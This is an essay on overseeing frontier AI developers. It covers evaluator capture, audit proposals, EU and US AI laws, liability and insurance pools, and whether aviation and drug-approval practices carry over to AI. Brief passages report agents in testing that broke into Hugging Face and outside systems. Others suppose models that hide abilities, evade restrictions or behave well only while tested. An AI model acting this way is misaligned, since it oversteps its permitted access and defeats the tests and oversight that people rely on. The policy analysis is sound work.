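Inspectors who work alongside a company's staff may adopt the company's point of view or come to depend on its approval, which regulators call capture. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine its supervision of banks before the financial crisis. Beim found that examiners deferred too much to the banks, and one employee reported seeing capture set in within three weeks of starting work. Examiners can also find a problem and fail to get it fixed. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open warnings from its supervisors when it collapsed in 2023, about three times as many as similar banks had.

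Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

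Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic published the terms of access, but the point about authority still holds. The objection about independence is harder to assess. METR has publicly contradicted Anthropic, which a fully captured evaluator would not do, but readers cannot know which criticisms it has softened to protect its access.

Money can influence auditors too. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts. In 2000, Andersen earned $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for other services. In response to the collapse, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of public companies and can punish them.

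In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested whether changing how auditors are assigned and paid would make their reports more accurate. They studied 473 factories in Gujarat, India, where many factories had to hire and pay their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit. For some of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. AI developers could pay into a similar fund. Repeating the measurements would be harder than it is for chimney smoke, which engineers can measure in a standard way, because there is no settled way to measure whether a model is hiding its aims.

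*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system of professional audits based on non-public information. The auditors would examine the whole organisation, including its security, internal use of models and safety decisions. Each audit would have one of four "assurance levels", based on how far readers can trust the result. Auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them at the lowest level, but could rule out serious deception by the company at the highest. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, for frontier AI generally, and the second-lowest as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They accept that nobody can yet carry out audits at the top two levels.

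To limit capture, the proposal includes standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period for people moving between auditors and developers. A body modelled on the PCAOB could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Audit findings would expire when their main assumptions stopped being true, since a change to a model can make the findings misleading within days. Several people behind the proposal work for organisations that could become auditors, so they have useful experience but also an interest in the outcome.

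In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) of METR doubts that AI is ready for auditing in this sense. She thinks developers' statements about loss of control are too vague to verify or disprove. She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other scientists could then judge the evaluators too, and a company would find it harder to benefit from hiring a friendly one. Publishing the evidence is a better safeguard against capture than trusting an evaluator's character, but it works only for evidence that a company lets outsiders publish.

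### What laws require

Public rules can give outsiders access that a company cannot withdraw. The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. Developers can follow the EU's voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to follow on 1 January 2027.

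| Rule | Risk assessment | Deadline for incident reports | Outside assessment | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, backed by the AI Act | Assess major risks before release, set criteria for accepting them and send a report to the regulator | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Required, with exceptions | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and a summary of the risk assessment for each new model | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Disclose any use of outside evaluators, but no duty to use them | $1 million per violation |
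| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework | 72 hours | No duty to commission one | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The Commission has the most power to stop a release because it can order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. The two state laws mainly require disclosure. California also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, so officials can learn about a danger before release. But a $1 million fine is small for a company with billions in revenue.

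All these laws use the amount of computation in training to help decide which models to cover. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ operations and California's is 10²⁶. Regulators can estimate computation more easily than danger, but developers are learning to get the same abilities from less computation, so a fixed threshold will miss increasingly capable models.

The definition of an incident also limits what regulators learn. Under a 72-hour deadline, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach by 15 August, almost four weeks earlier than it did, but only if the law counted the breach as an incident. Most of California's incident categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. One covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which would include some near misses. The EU code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, which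 must be reported within five days.

August (2026), in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, describes a near miss that these rules would not cover. August, a professional AI auditor, found that a university's chatbot had opened students' personal records while answering general questions about the academic calendar. Engineers fixed the fault without officially recording it. The EU's separate reporting duties for "high-risk" AI systems, which begin only in December 2027, would not cover this chatbot. Even for systems they do cover, a near miss without harm would not count as a serious incident.

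August wants governments to register frontier models before release, set fixed deadlines for reporting incidents, and extend independent audits to the places where companies test their models. The last proposal would address a gap, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Claude models that entered outside systems were all being tested at the time. August would probably gain business from compulsory audits, but so would most people with the experience to propose them.

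The federal government has relied on promises from AI companies. According to Anthropic, the companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before they know the full standards. Because the accord is voluntary, a company that dislikes an auditor's findings could leave without breaking any law.

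### Making companies pay

Liability gives a company a reason to prevent harm even where no regulator has written a rule. Its effect weakens when the possible harm exceeds everything the company owns. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion could spend $200 million to remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The safeguard would save society an expected $1 billion. But the company can lose at most $50 billion, so its own expected saving is only $50 million, and it has no financial reason to pay for the safeguard. Economists call such a company "judgment-proof".

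Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power. Companies would not build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them, and insurers would cover only a small part of the possible damage. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited the industry's liability, and later amendments created the present system, which has two layers:

1. The owner of each large nuclear plant buys $500 million of private insurance.
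2. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's large reactors contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, in yearly instalments.

With about 95 reactors, the two layers total roughly $16 billion. If damages exceed that, Congress has to decide how to compensate victims. In a major accident, owners give up most of their legal defences, so victims do not have to prove negligence. Claims and legal costs after Three Mile Island came to about $71 million, which private insurance covered. No accident has required the second layer.

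The second layer gives every owner a financial interest in every other owner's safety, because a company with ten reactors could owe $1.58 billion for another company's mistake. The limit also works as a subsidy, since owners do not pay for damage above it, which could be very large. Japanese law had required Fukushima's operator to arrange ¥120 billion of cover for the site, but by 2023 the government expected compensation alone to reach ¥9.2 trillion, about 77 times as much.

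Insurers cannot close such a gap just by charging more. A car insurer can pay this year's claims from this year's premiums because roughly the same share of its customers crash every year. A $1 trillion disaster with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year has an expected cost of $1 billion a year, but the insurer would need the whole $1 trillion available from the first day. In 2024, the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, had about $700 billion of capital combined.

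AI developers know about this limit. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic incident could exceed the capacity of insurance markets. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, found that some insurers had also started to exclude ordinary AI risks from their policies. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, CSIS considers this a lost opportunity because insurers can make voluntary standards effective. For instance, insurers grade how strictly American towns enforce building codes and set premiums accordingly, so most towns adopt the codes.

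### A mutual insurer for AI developers

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, with Cristian Trout and Rune Kvist, September 2026) proposes that frontier developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. The mutual would enforce safety standards, review members' incidents and pool safety research. Courts are slow, and most cases end in settlements written by lawyers, without an expert investigation of what went wrong. A mutual would have reason to investigate because its members would pay for the next accident. It would combine reviews like INPO's with cost sharing like Price-Anderson's.

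Mutuals have encouraged prevention before. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, give the example of the Philadelphia Contributionship, which Benjamin Franklin founded in 1752 to insure houses against fire. It spread fire-prevention practices, improved firefighters' equipment and encouraged people to build in brick. But fires were common enough for the insurer to learn which houses burned, whereas an AI mutual would have no such record for catastrophes. At least two of the proposal's supporters, Trout and Dattani, work for a company that insures AI risks.

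A more basic difficulty is that the pool would have few members. If six developers wanted to match the $16 billion nuclear pool, each would have to promise about $2.7 billion. That would just cover the Treasury's imaginary attack on Virginia's data centres. At £2 million per life, the figure in the chemical plant example, an event that killed a million people would cost £2 trillion, well over a hundred times the pool. The developers also use similar training methods, so one undiscovered weakness could affect several members in the same year, when each would be least able to pay for the others.

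Members who own their insurer might also set lenient standards or use strict ones to keep smaller competitors out. Competition law could make it risky for them to agree on when to delay a model. A member that disliked the rules could leave and set up a captive, an insurance company it alone owns. The captive would give no outsider a reason to check the member's work. A law requiring outside cover would prevent this, but insurers would then have to price the risk. An exercise like the one Carpenter proposes could help them estimate the cost of a catastrophe, though not necessarily its probability.

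Other proposals aim to raise more money or involve more people in checking. One on Lawfare, a legal and security policy site, would make frontier developers jointly liable for catastrophic damage beyond what the responsible company could pay. This would give them a reason to monitor each other, but would also make careful companies pay for damage caused by reckless ones. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for compulsory liability insurance over a system in which developers choose their own verifiers. It cites American car insurers, which fund independent safety ratings because they pay when cars cause harm.

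*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) suggests catastrophe bonds. Investors put up money in advance and earn interest, but lose some or all of it if a specified disaster happens. If one developer had to pay $30 million a year on a $500 million bond while a competitor paid $15 million on a bond of the same size, other people would learn that investors considered the first developer riskier. The price would still only reflect the opinion of investors, who have no more experience of AI catastrophes than anyone else. They could also lose money because the disaster was unclearly defined, so they would charge extra for that risk.

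*Underwriting the Agent Economy* expects the most extreme risks to require some combination of a mutual insurer, catastrophe bonds, special liability rules and government support. Government support would let victims receive more money, but it would weaken developers' incentives to prevent harm unless each developer paid for it according to its risk. None of these arrangements can compensate anyone for human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI. Insurers could still help prevent these outcomes by requiring safeguards, such as better containment of agents during tests, that also reduce smaller, insurable losses. They would need to be able to refuse cover to enforce this requirement, and a refusal would stop a release only if the law required developers to have insurance.

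## Deciding whether a practice will work for AI

People who want outside oversight of AI usually name an existing body as their model, and in 2026 the heads of three frontier developers each named a different one. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants an FAA for AI, with the power to block a release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers a body like FINRA, which is funded by industry and polices American stockbrokers. Sam Altman of OpenAI prefers one like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world. In May, a White House adviser added the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to the list, saying that AI models should reach the public only after they are proven safe, "just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).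 The order that President Trump signed in June only encouraged companies to share models with the government before release, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

Each of these bodies works under conditions that AI may lack, so naming one does not show that a copy would make AI safer.

### The argument for borrowing

The case for carrying safety practices over to AI has three premises:

1. AI failures arise in organisations and systems like those of other industries.
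2. Certain practices have reduced such failures there.
3. The causes of that success are present for AI, or people can create them.

A safety-critical system is usually defined as one whose failure could kill people or seriously damage property. Feakins and colleagues point out that some uses of frontier AI meet this definition. Kroll and colleagues argue that AI systems are "not so novel nor resistant to assessment". Older technology has also behaved in ways that baffled its makers. On one space shuttle mission, a crack turned an electronic part into a different kind of part, and the control units began to get different readings from the same sensors. In July 2024, a faulty update to a security program crashed about 8.5 million computers and disrupted airports and hospitals.

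Kroll and colleagues also cite Air France flight 447. In 2009 ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off as designed, and the confused crew lost control. All 228 people on board died. Certification had covered the autopilot but not how pilots and automation would work together. An AI developer that tests its model but not how people rely on it would make the same mistake. These examples support the first premise, but engineers could eventually explain the cracked part, whereas nobody can yet explain most odd behaviour in a trained model.

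*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) finds that AI companies have the organisational conditions that preceded the *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and 737 MAX disasters. It notes that this evidence is consistent with AI companies drifting towards danger but does not prove that they are. It also says that AI developers are more aware of such risks than NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage.

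Some of the better evidence for the second premise comes from the US Navy's submarines. The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, the year it started its SUBSAFE safety programme. It has lost one since, the *Scorpion* in 1968. The Navy had cut safety work from the *Scorpion*'s overhaul to get it back to sea sooner. Nobody has established why it sank, and submarines improved in other ways too, but comparing one organisation before and after a change is more informative than studying one that was always safe.

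Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. Practices for running an organisation seem the easiest to borrow. Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve safety frameworks and found that a company that matched whichever competitor did best on each point would score 75% on governance but only 39% on analysing risk. They suggest that companies can copy governance from other industries, but that some methods of analysing AI risk do not exist yet.

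### Eight differences

Critics of borrowing list ways in which AI differs from aircraft, drugs and reactors. Each difference rules out some practices and leaves others intact.

Opacity is the most familiar obstacle to applying other industries' safety practices to AI. After an engine broke apart on a Southwest Airlines flight in 2018, investigators traced the accident to a fatigue crack in a fan blade that had been through 32,636 flights. They found 15 other cracked blades with about 33,000 flights each, so airlines knew which blades to inspect. *We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, contrasts this with AI models, which are "grown rather than crafted". The AI Now Institute (2024) says the drug industry was also largely opaque until regulators made companies do research and document it. Doctors also used general anaesthetics safely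 for generations without knowing exactly how they worked. Opacity therefore blocks practices that require knowing how a system works, but not those that measure results. A law can require a company to look for an explanation, but it can't guarantee that the company will find one.

A general-purpose model also has no fixed list of uses, while a regulator approves a drug for a particular disease. Doctors do prescribe drugs for unapproved purposes, in about a fifth of American prescriptions by one estimate, but they are trained to make that choice, and most AI users have no trained adviser. Listing harms is more practical than listing uses. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes compulsory outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Testing for four dangers is manageable, but it may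 miss dangers that aren't on the list.

Developers replace models far faster than manufacturers replace aircraft. The FAA takes between five and nine years to certify a new type of aircraft, while a company that released a model every ten weeks would release 26 in five years. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) therefore calls an audit before release a moving target. Regulators have faster routes for routine changes. For example, manufacturers often update the strains in flu vaccines, and regulators do not require a large new trial each time because the production method stays the same and has a long record. Nobody has comparable grounds for assuming that a newly trained model is as safe as the last one. Governments could also slow releases, since the pace of releases is a commercial decision.

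Stelling and colleagues warn that advanced models, unlike aircraft parts, might conceal dangerous abilities or evade restrictions. The nearest precedent is probably Volkswagen, which sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced emissions during them. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers exposed the problem by measuring emissions in ordinary driving, and European regulators now require road tests. AI testers can likewise compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in use. However, Volkswagen's engineers had written the deception into the software, where investigators could find it. A model could learn to deceive without anyone intending it, and no one knows how to search a model reliably for such behaviour, so every practice that depends on test results is weaker for AI.

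Malicious users are a separate problem because, unlike bad weather in aviation, they search for weak points. Nuclear plants also face deliberate attack, so the NRC specifies what kind of attackers a plant must be able to repel and stages mock assaults at least once every three years. But attacking a model doesn't carry the risk of being shot, and an attacker can try thousands of wordings from home and publish the one that works. AI developers have more to learn here from computer security, where defenders expect constant attacks, although that field has a much worse record than aviation.

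Copying makes AI failures harder to contain. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) notes that a failed drug usually sits on a shelf, where it endangers nobody, but a thief could run a stolen model anywhere. Aviation regulators can ground every aircraft of a type, but nobody can recall a model that the public has downloaded. Recall suits a model that runs only on its developer's computers even better than it suits drugs, because the company can switch the model off within minutes.

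Competition may push developers to put speed before safety. Kroll and colleagues find the same haste in older disasters, and Boeing rushed the design of the 737 MAX to compete with a new Airbus. Rules that bind every competitor make being careful less of a disadvantage. They can also apply to foreign companies, since an aircraft maker needs approval from the authorities wherever it wants its aircraft to fly. Governments could likewise require AI companies to get approval before offering a model in their country, but this would not affect models that a foreign company uses only internally.

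Finally, a failure may do so much harm that there is no chance to apply its lessons. The If Anyone Builds It website argues that humanity gets only one real attempt at controlling superhuman AI. During the Second World War, some physicists feared that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. According to the website, Arthur Compton decided he would leave the project if the chance was above three in a million. The physicists could not run a trial, but they understood the physics well enough to calculate that the bomb was safe in this respect. AI researchers have no theory that would support such a calculation. Near misses and lesser incidents can still reveal faults in advance, so practices borrowed from other industries may reduce the chance of a permanent loss of control. However, no industry's record can show by how much.

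### Three claims and the nuclear analogy

Arguments about borrowing safety practices from other industries often go wrong because people use evidence for a modest claim to defend a larger one. The most modest claim is that an analogy helps people ask good questions. A larger claim is that a particular practice would reduce the risk from AI. The largest is that the practice would provide as much assurance for AI as it does in its original industry. A person can accept the first claim and reject the others. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission critical* (2023), for example, says that AI has no perfect analogue but that other sectors offer both good practices and failures to avoid.

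In the debate over nuclear analogies, for example, people easily mix these claims up. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many of them use that history in ways that don't require the technologies to be very similar. Some borrow concepts such as deterrence. Others take warnings from failures such as the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, according to one account because it seemed designed to preserve America's lead, and countries could reject an AI treaty for the same reason. Hatz finds that only transferring a policy directly requires the two fields to be closely alike.

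AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues against applying non-proliferation methods directly to AI. It argues that non-proliferation works like an export cartel, which needs a scarce ingredient that members can withhold, such as the plutonium or enriched uranium in a bomb. AI developers need advanced chips, but smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of these to China, and better algorithms can reduce the number required. AI is also useful for far more purposes than nuclear technology. Its strategic value grows gradually with its quality, whereas a single crude bomb transforms a country's position.

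These are good reasons to doubt that an "IAEA for AI" could stop powerful models from spreading. They are not conclusive, because some of the researchers in Hatz's review think inspectors could learn to verify how chips are used, even though chips emit no detectable radiation. The reasons also have little bearing on the practices that prevent reactor meltdowns, which do not depend on keeping a material scarce. The same article recommends the FDA and the International Civil Aviation Organization as better models, so it opposes one nuclear precedent rather than borrowing in general.

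In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, also questions the claim that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses while AI has none. Röhrlich points out that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were disputes about where that line was, and governments had to negotiate it. They may be able to negotiate one for AI too, but the process could be slow. The IAEA did not open until 1957, twelve years after Hiroshima.

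### A procedure

A decision maker can avoid much of this confusion by judging one practice at a time:

1. Name the practice precisely. "An FDA for AI" could mean a dozen things, but "no public release until a regulator has seen the results of a registered trial" means only one.
2. Find out what made the practice work in its own industry.
3. Check whether AI has each of those conditions, or whether someone could create it.
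4. Adapt the practice to make up for missing conditions, or drop it.
5. Decide in advance what result would show that it had failed.

Carpenter and Ezell carried out the second and third steps for drug approval. The fifth step is easy to neglect because people who have fought for a new rule seldom want to say what would make them abandon it.

### Aircraft type certification

A type certificate is a regulator's approval of an aircraft design. The manufacturer explains how people will use the aircraft, agrees with the regulator on the standards that apply, and then shows through tests and analysis that the design meets them. According to EASA's *Aircraft certification*, manufacturers of large aircraft have five years to do this, which can be extended. The regulator must separately approve any later major change to the design.

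Aircraft certification works partly because the manufacturer builds every plane to the approved design. The standards also incorporate lessons from earlier crashes. Regulators know roughly how airlines will use the aircraft, can refuse a certificate, and can check their judgement against the service record of similar designs.

AI meets the first condition better than aviation does, since copies of a model are exactly alike. But customers can give a model new tools and instructions, or train it further, and any of these may change what it does. The biggest gap is in standards. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* notes that people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about what makes an aircraft airworthy. The US government has been writing a framework for vetting frontier models, but the White House said in August that it would not publish it (Forlini 2026, *‘Baffling’: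 White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Outside experts who can't read the framework can't check it for mistakes, as they can with aviation standards.

A workable version of certification would cover a model together with its safeguards, tools and permitted uses, and would address only a short list of dangers, such as Amodei's four. The certificate would lapse after perhaps six months, or sooner if the developer changed anything important. The regulator could start with firm standards for the equipment around the model, such as network barriers and shutdown controls, and add standards for the model itself as tests improved. The FAA already writes "special conditions" for features that its ordinary standards do not cover. But temporary standards cannot make up for missing experience. The FAA wrote special conditions for the 787's lithium-ion batteries, which then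 overheated far more often than Boeing had estimated.

The FAA certified the 737 MAX as an amendment to its approval of an earlier 737. The process took about five years but did not expose the danger of relying on one sensor. Like Boeing, AI developers would have an incentive to present a new model as a minor update. The regulator should therefore treat every newly trained model as a new design unless the developer can show otherwise.

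To see whether the scheme works, the regulator could invite outside testers to attack each certified model for three months after release. It might declare in advance that the scheme has failed if, out of say 20 models certified in two years, testers find more than four with a serious fault of a kind the certificate covered. It should also be worried if it has never refused a certificate or required a change.

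On balance, type certification is worth adapting for AI as a power to stop releases with known dangers. It would probably reduce risk, because a developer that has to satisfy someone else will look harder for faults. It would not give the public the assurance that airline passengers have, because AI has neither the standards nor the service record that support an aircraft's certificate.

### Phased drug trials

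A drug company must notify the FDA before it tests a new drug on people. In phase 1, a small group of people, usually healthy volunteers, takes the drug while doctors watch for toxic effects. Phases 2 and 3 involve progressively more patients, and often compare the drug with a different treatment given to a randomly chosen group. The FDA examines the results, decides whether the company may sell the drug, and can require further studies afterwards.

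Carpenter and Ezell explain why drug approval works. The product is a specific molecule, doctors know most of the harms to look for, and a company would struggle to hide a trial or sell a drug secretly. The regulator's veto gives companies a reason to test more than they otherwise would. It also gives them a reason to behave well, because they will need approval for their next drug. The veto has force because most drugs that enter human testing fail (Petrie-Flom Center, *AI in Medicine*, 2026).

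Drug trials also depend on the fact that a bad reaction normally harms only the person who took the drug, so a company can learn about a danger by exposing 50 volunteers to it. But if a developer gave 50 people a model that could help make a pathogen, one malicious user could endanger everyone else. AI developers also lack a settled list of harms. And a model can be dangerous before any trial begins if someone steals it or if it acts on its own inside the company.

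Even in medicine, trials miss rare harms. US regulators approved RotaShield, a vaccine against a stomach virus, in 1998 after trials in roughly 10,000 infants. Within a year, reports from doctors linked it to a dangerous bowel obstruction in about 1 in 10,000 vaccinated infants, and the manufacturer withdrew it. The main trials of two later vaccines against the virus each enrolled more than 60,000 infants. The system recovered because doctors reported the cases and the vaccine harmed few children before it was withdrawn.

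An AI version could increase exposure in stages:

- Outside testers attack the model on an isolated network.
- A few hundred vetted users work with it while the developer logs everything they do.
- The developer offers it to a small share of the public, then to everyone.

Before each stage, the developer would register what it planned to measure and what result would make it stop. An independent board could end the trial early, as such boards do in medicine. When researchers can't safely test a danger on the public, they can measure a harmless substitute. In 2024 OpenAI gave 100 people tasks related to planning a biological attack. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4. The group with GPT-4 did slightly better, but the difference could have been due to chance.

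Companies' promises to study a product after release need a deadline with consequences. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 such promises. By then an AI model would be long obsolete. A regulator could instead approve a model for a few months at a time and renew the approval only when the results arrived.

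This scheme also needs a way to tell whether it has failed. If 300 vetted users work with a model for 30 days, they produce 9,000 user-days of experience and have only about a 1 in 8,000 chance of missing a fault that occurs independently, on average once in 1,000 user-days. If a fault that common is discovered only after public release, either the vetted users were unlike the public or nobody examined the logs properly, and the second stage needs a new design.

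Opponents of drug-style approval worry more about who would control it and who could afford it than about whether it would work. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that "paperwork favors the powerful", and that requiring approval for a tool that produces speech may violate the US constitution. The Cato Institute (2026) expects governments to use approval power against companies they dislike. A regulator could reduce both problems by exempting less capable models and publishing its pass marks in advance, which would make politically motivated refusals easier to challenge in court. The regulator would still have some discretion, and large companies would still find the rules easier to follow than small ones.

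Phased trials suit AI better than type certification where faults are fairly common and limited in their effects. They measure what a model does, so nobody has to understand how it works, and developers can repeat the early stages for each new model within weeks. They are much weaker against catastrophes. Results on a substitute task may not predict a real attack, and a model that recognises the trial may behave well only until it ends. Drug trials avoid this second problem because a patient's liver cannot recognise a trial and change how it responds.

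### Industries that never became safe

Aviation and medicine adopted these practices after people had died. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* recounts that in 1916 US officials tested a popular snake-oil ointment, found that it was mostly mineral oil, and fined its seller $20. Congress did not require companies to show that new drugs were safe until 1938, after a medicine made with a poisonous solvent had killed more than 100 people. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States, Congress also required proof that new drugs worked. Each disaster was small enough for the country to recover and change the law.

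Some dangerous industries never became safe. The passenger airship industry collapsed after the *Hindenburg* burned in 1937. Banking survived but still has crises, even though regulators receive hundreds of figures from each large bank every quarter, and Carpenter and Ezell count more than 60,000 bank examiners in US government agencies. Stress tests before the 2008 crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Ordinary software has had decades of standards and testing, but one bad update still stopped millions of computers in 2024.

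Banks have inspectors, audits and incident reports, just as airlines and nuclear reactors do, yet banks still fail. They might fail more often without inspection, but inspection is not enough to prevent failure. Someone who studied only airlines and reactors could miss this and conclude that these practices made them safe. AI developers resemble banks in some ways that they do not resemble airlines. They change their products quickly, face people who profit from finding weaknesses, and can all be exposed to the same hidden flaw. A government designing an AI regulator should therefore study why bank supervision failed as closely as why aviation succeeded.
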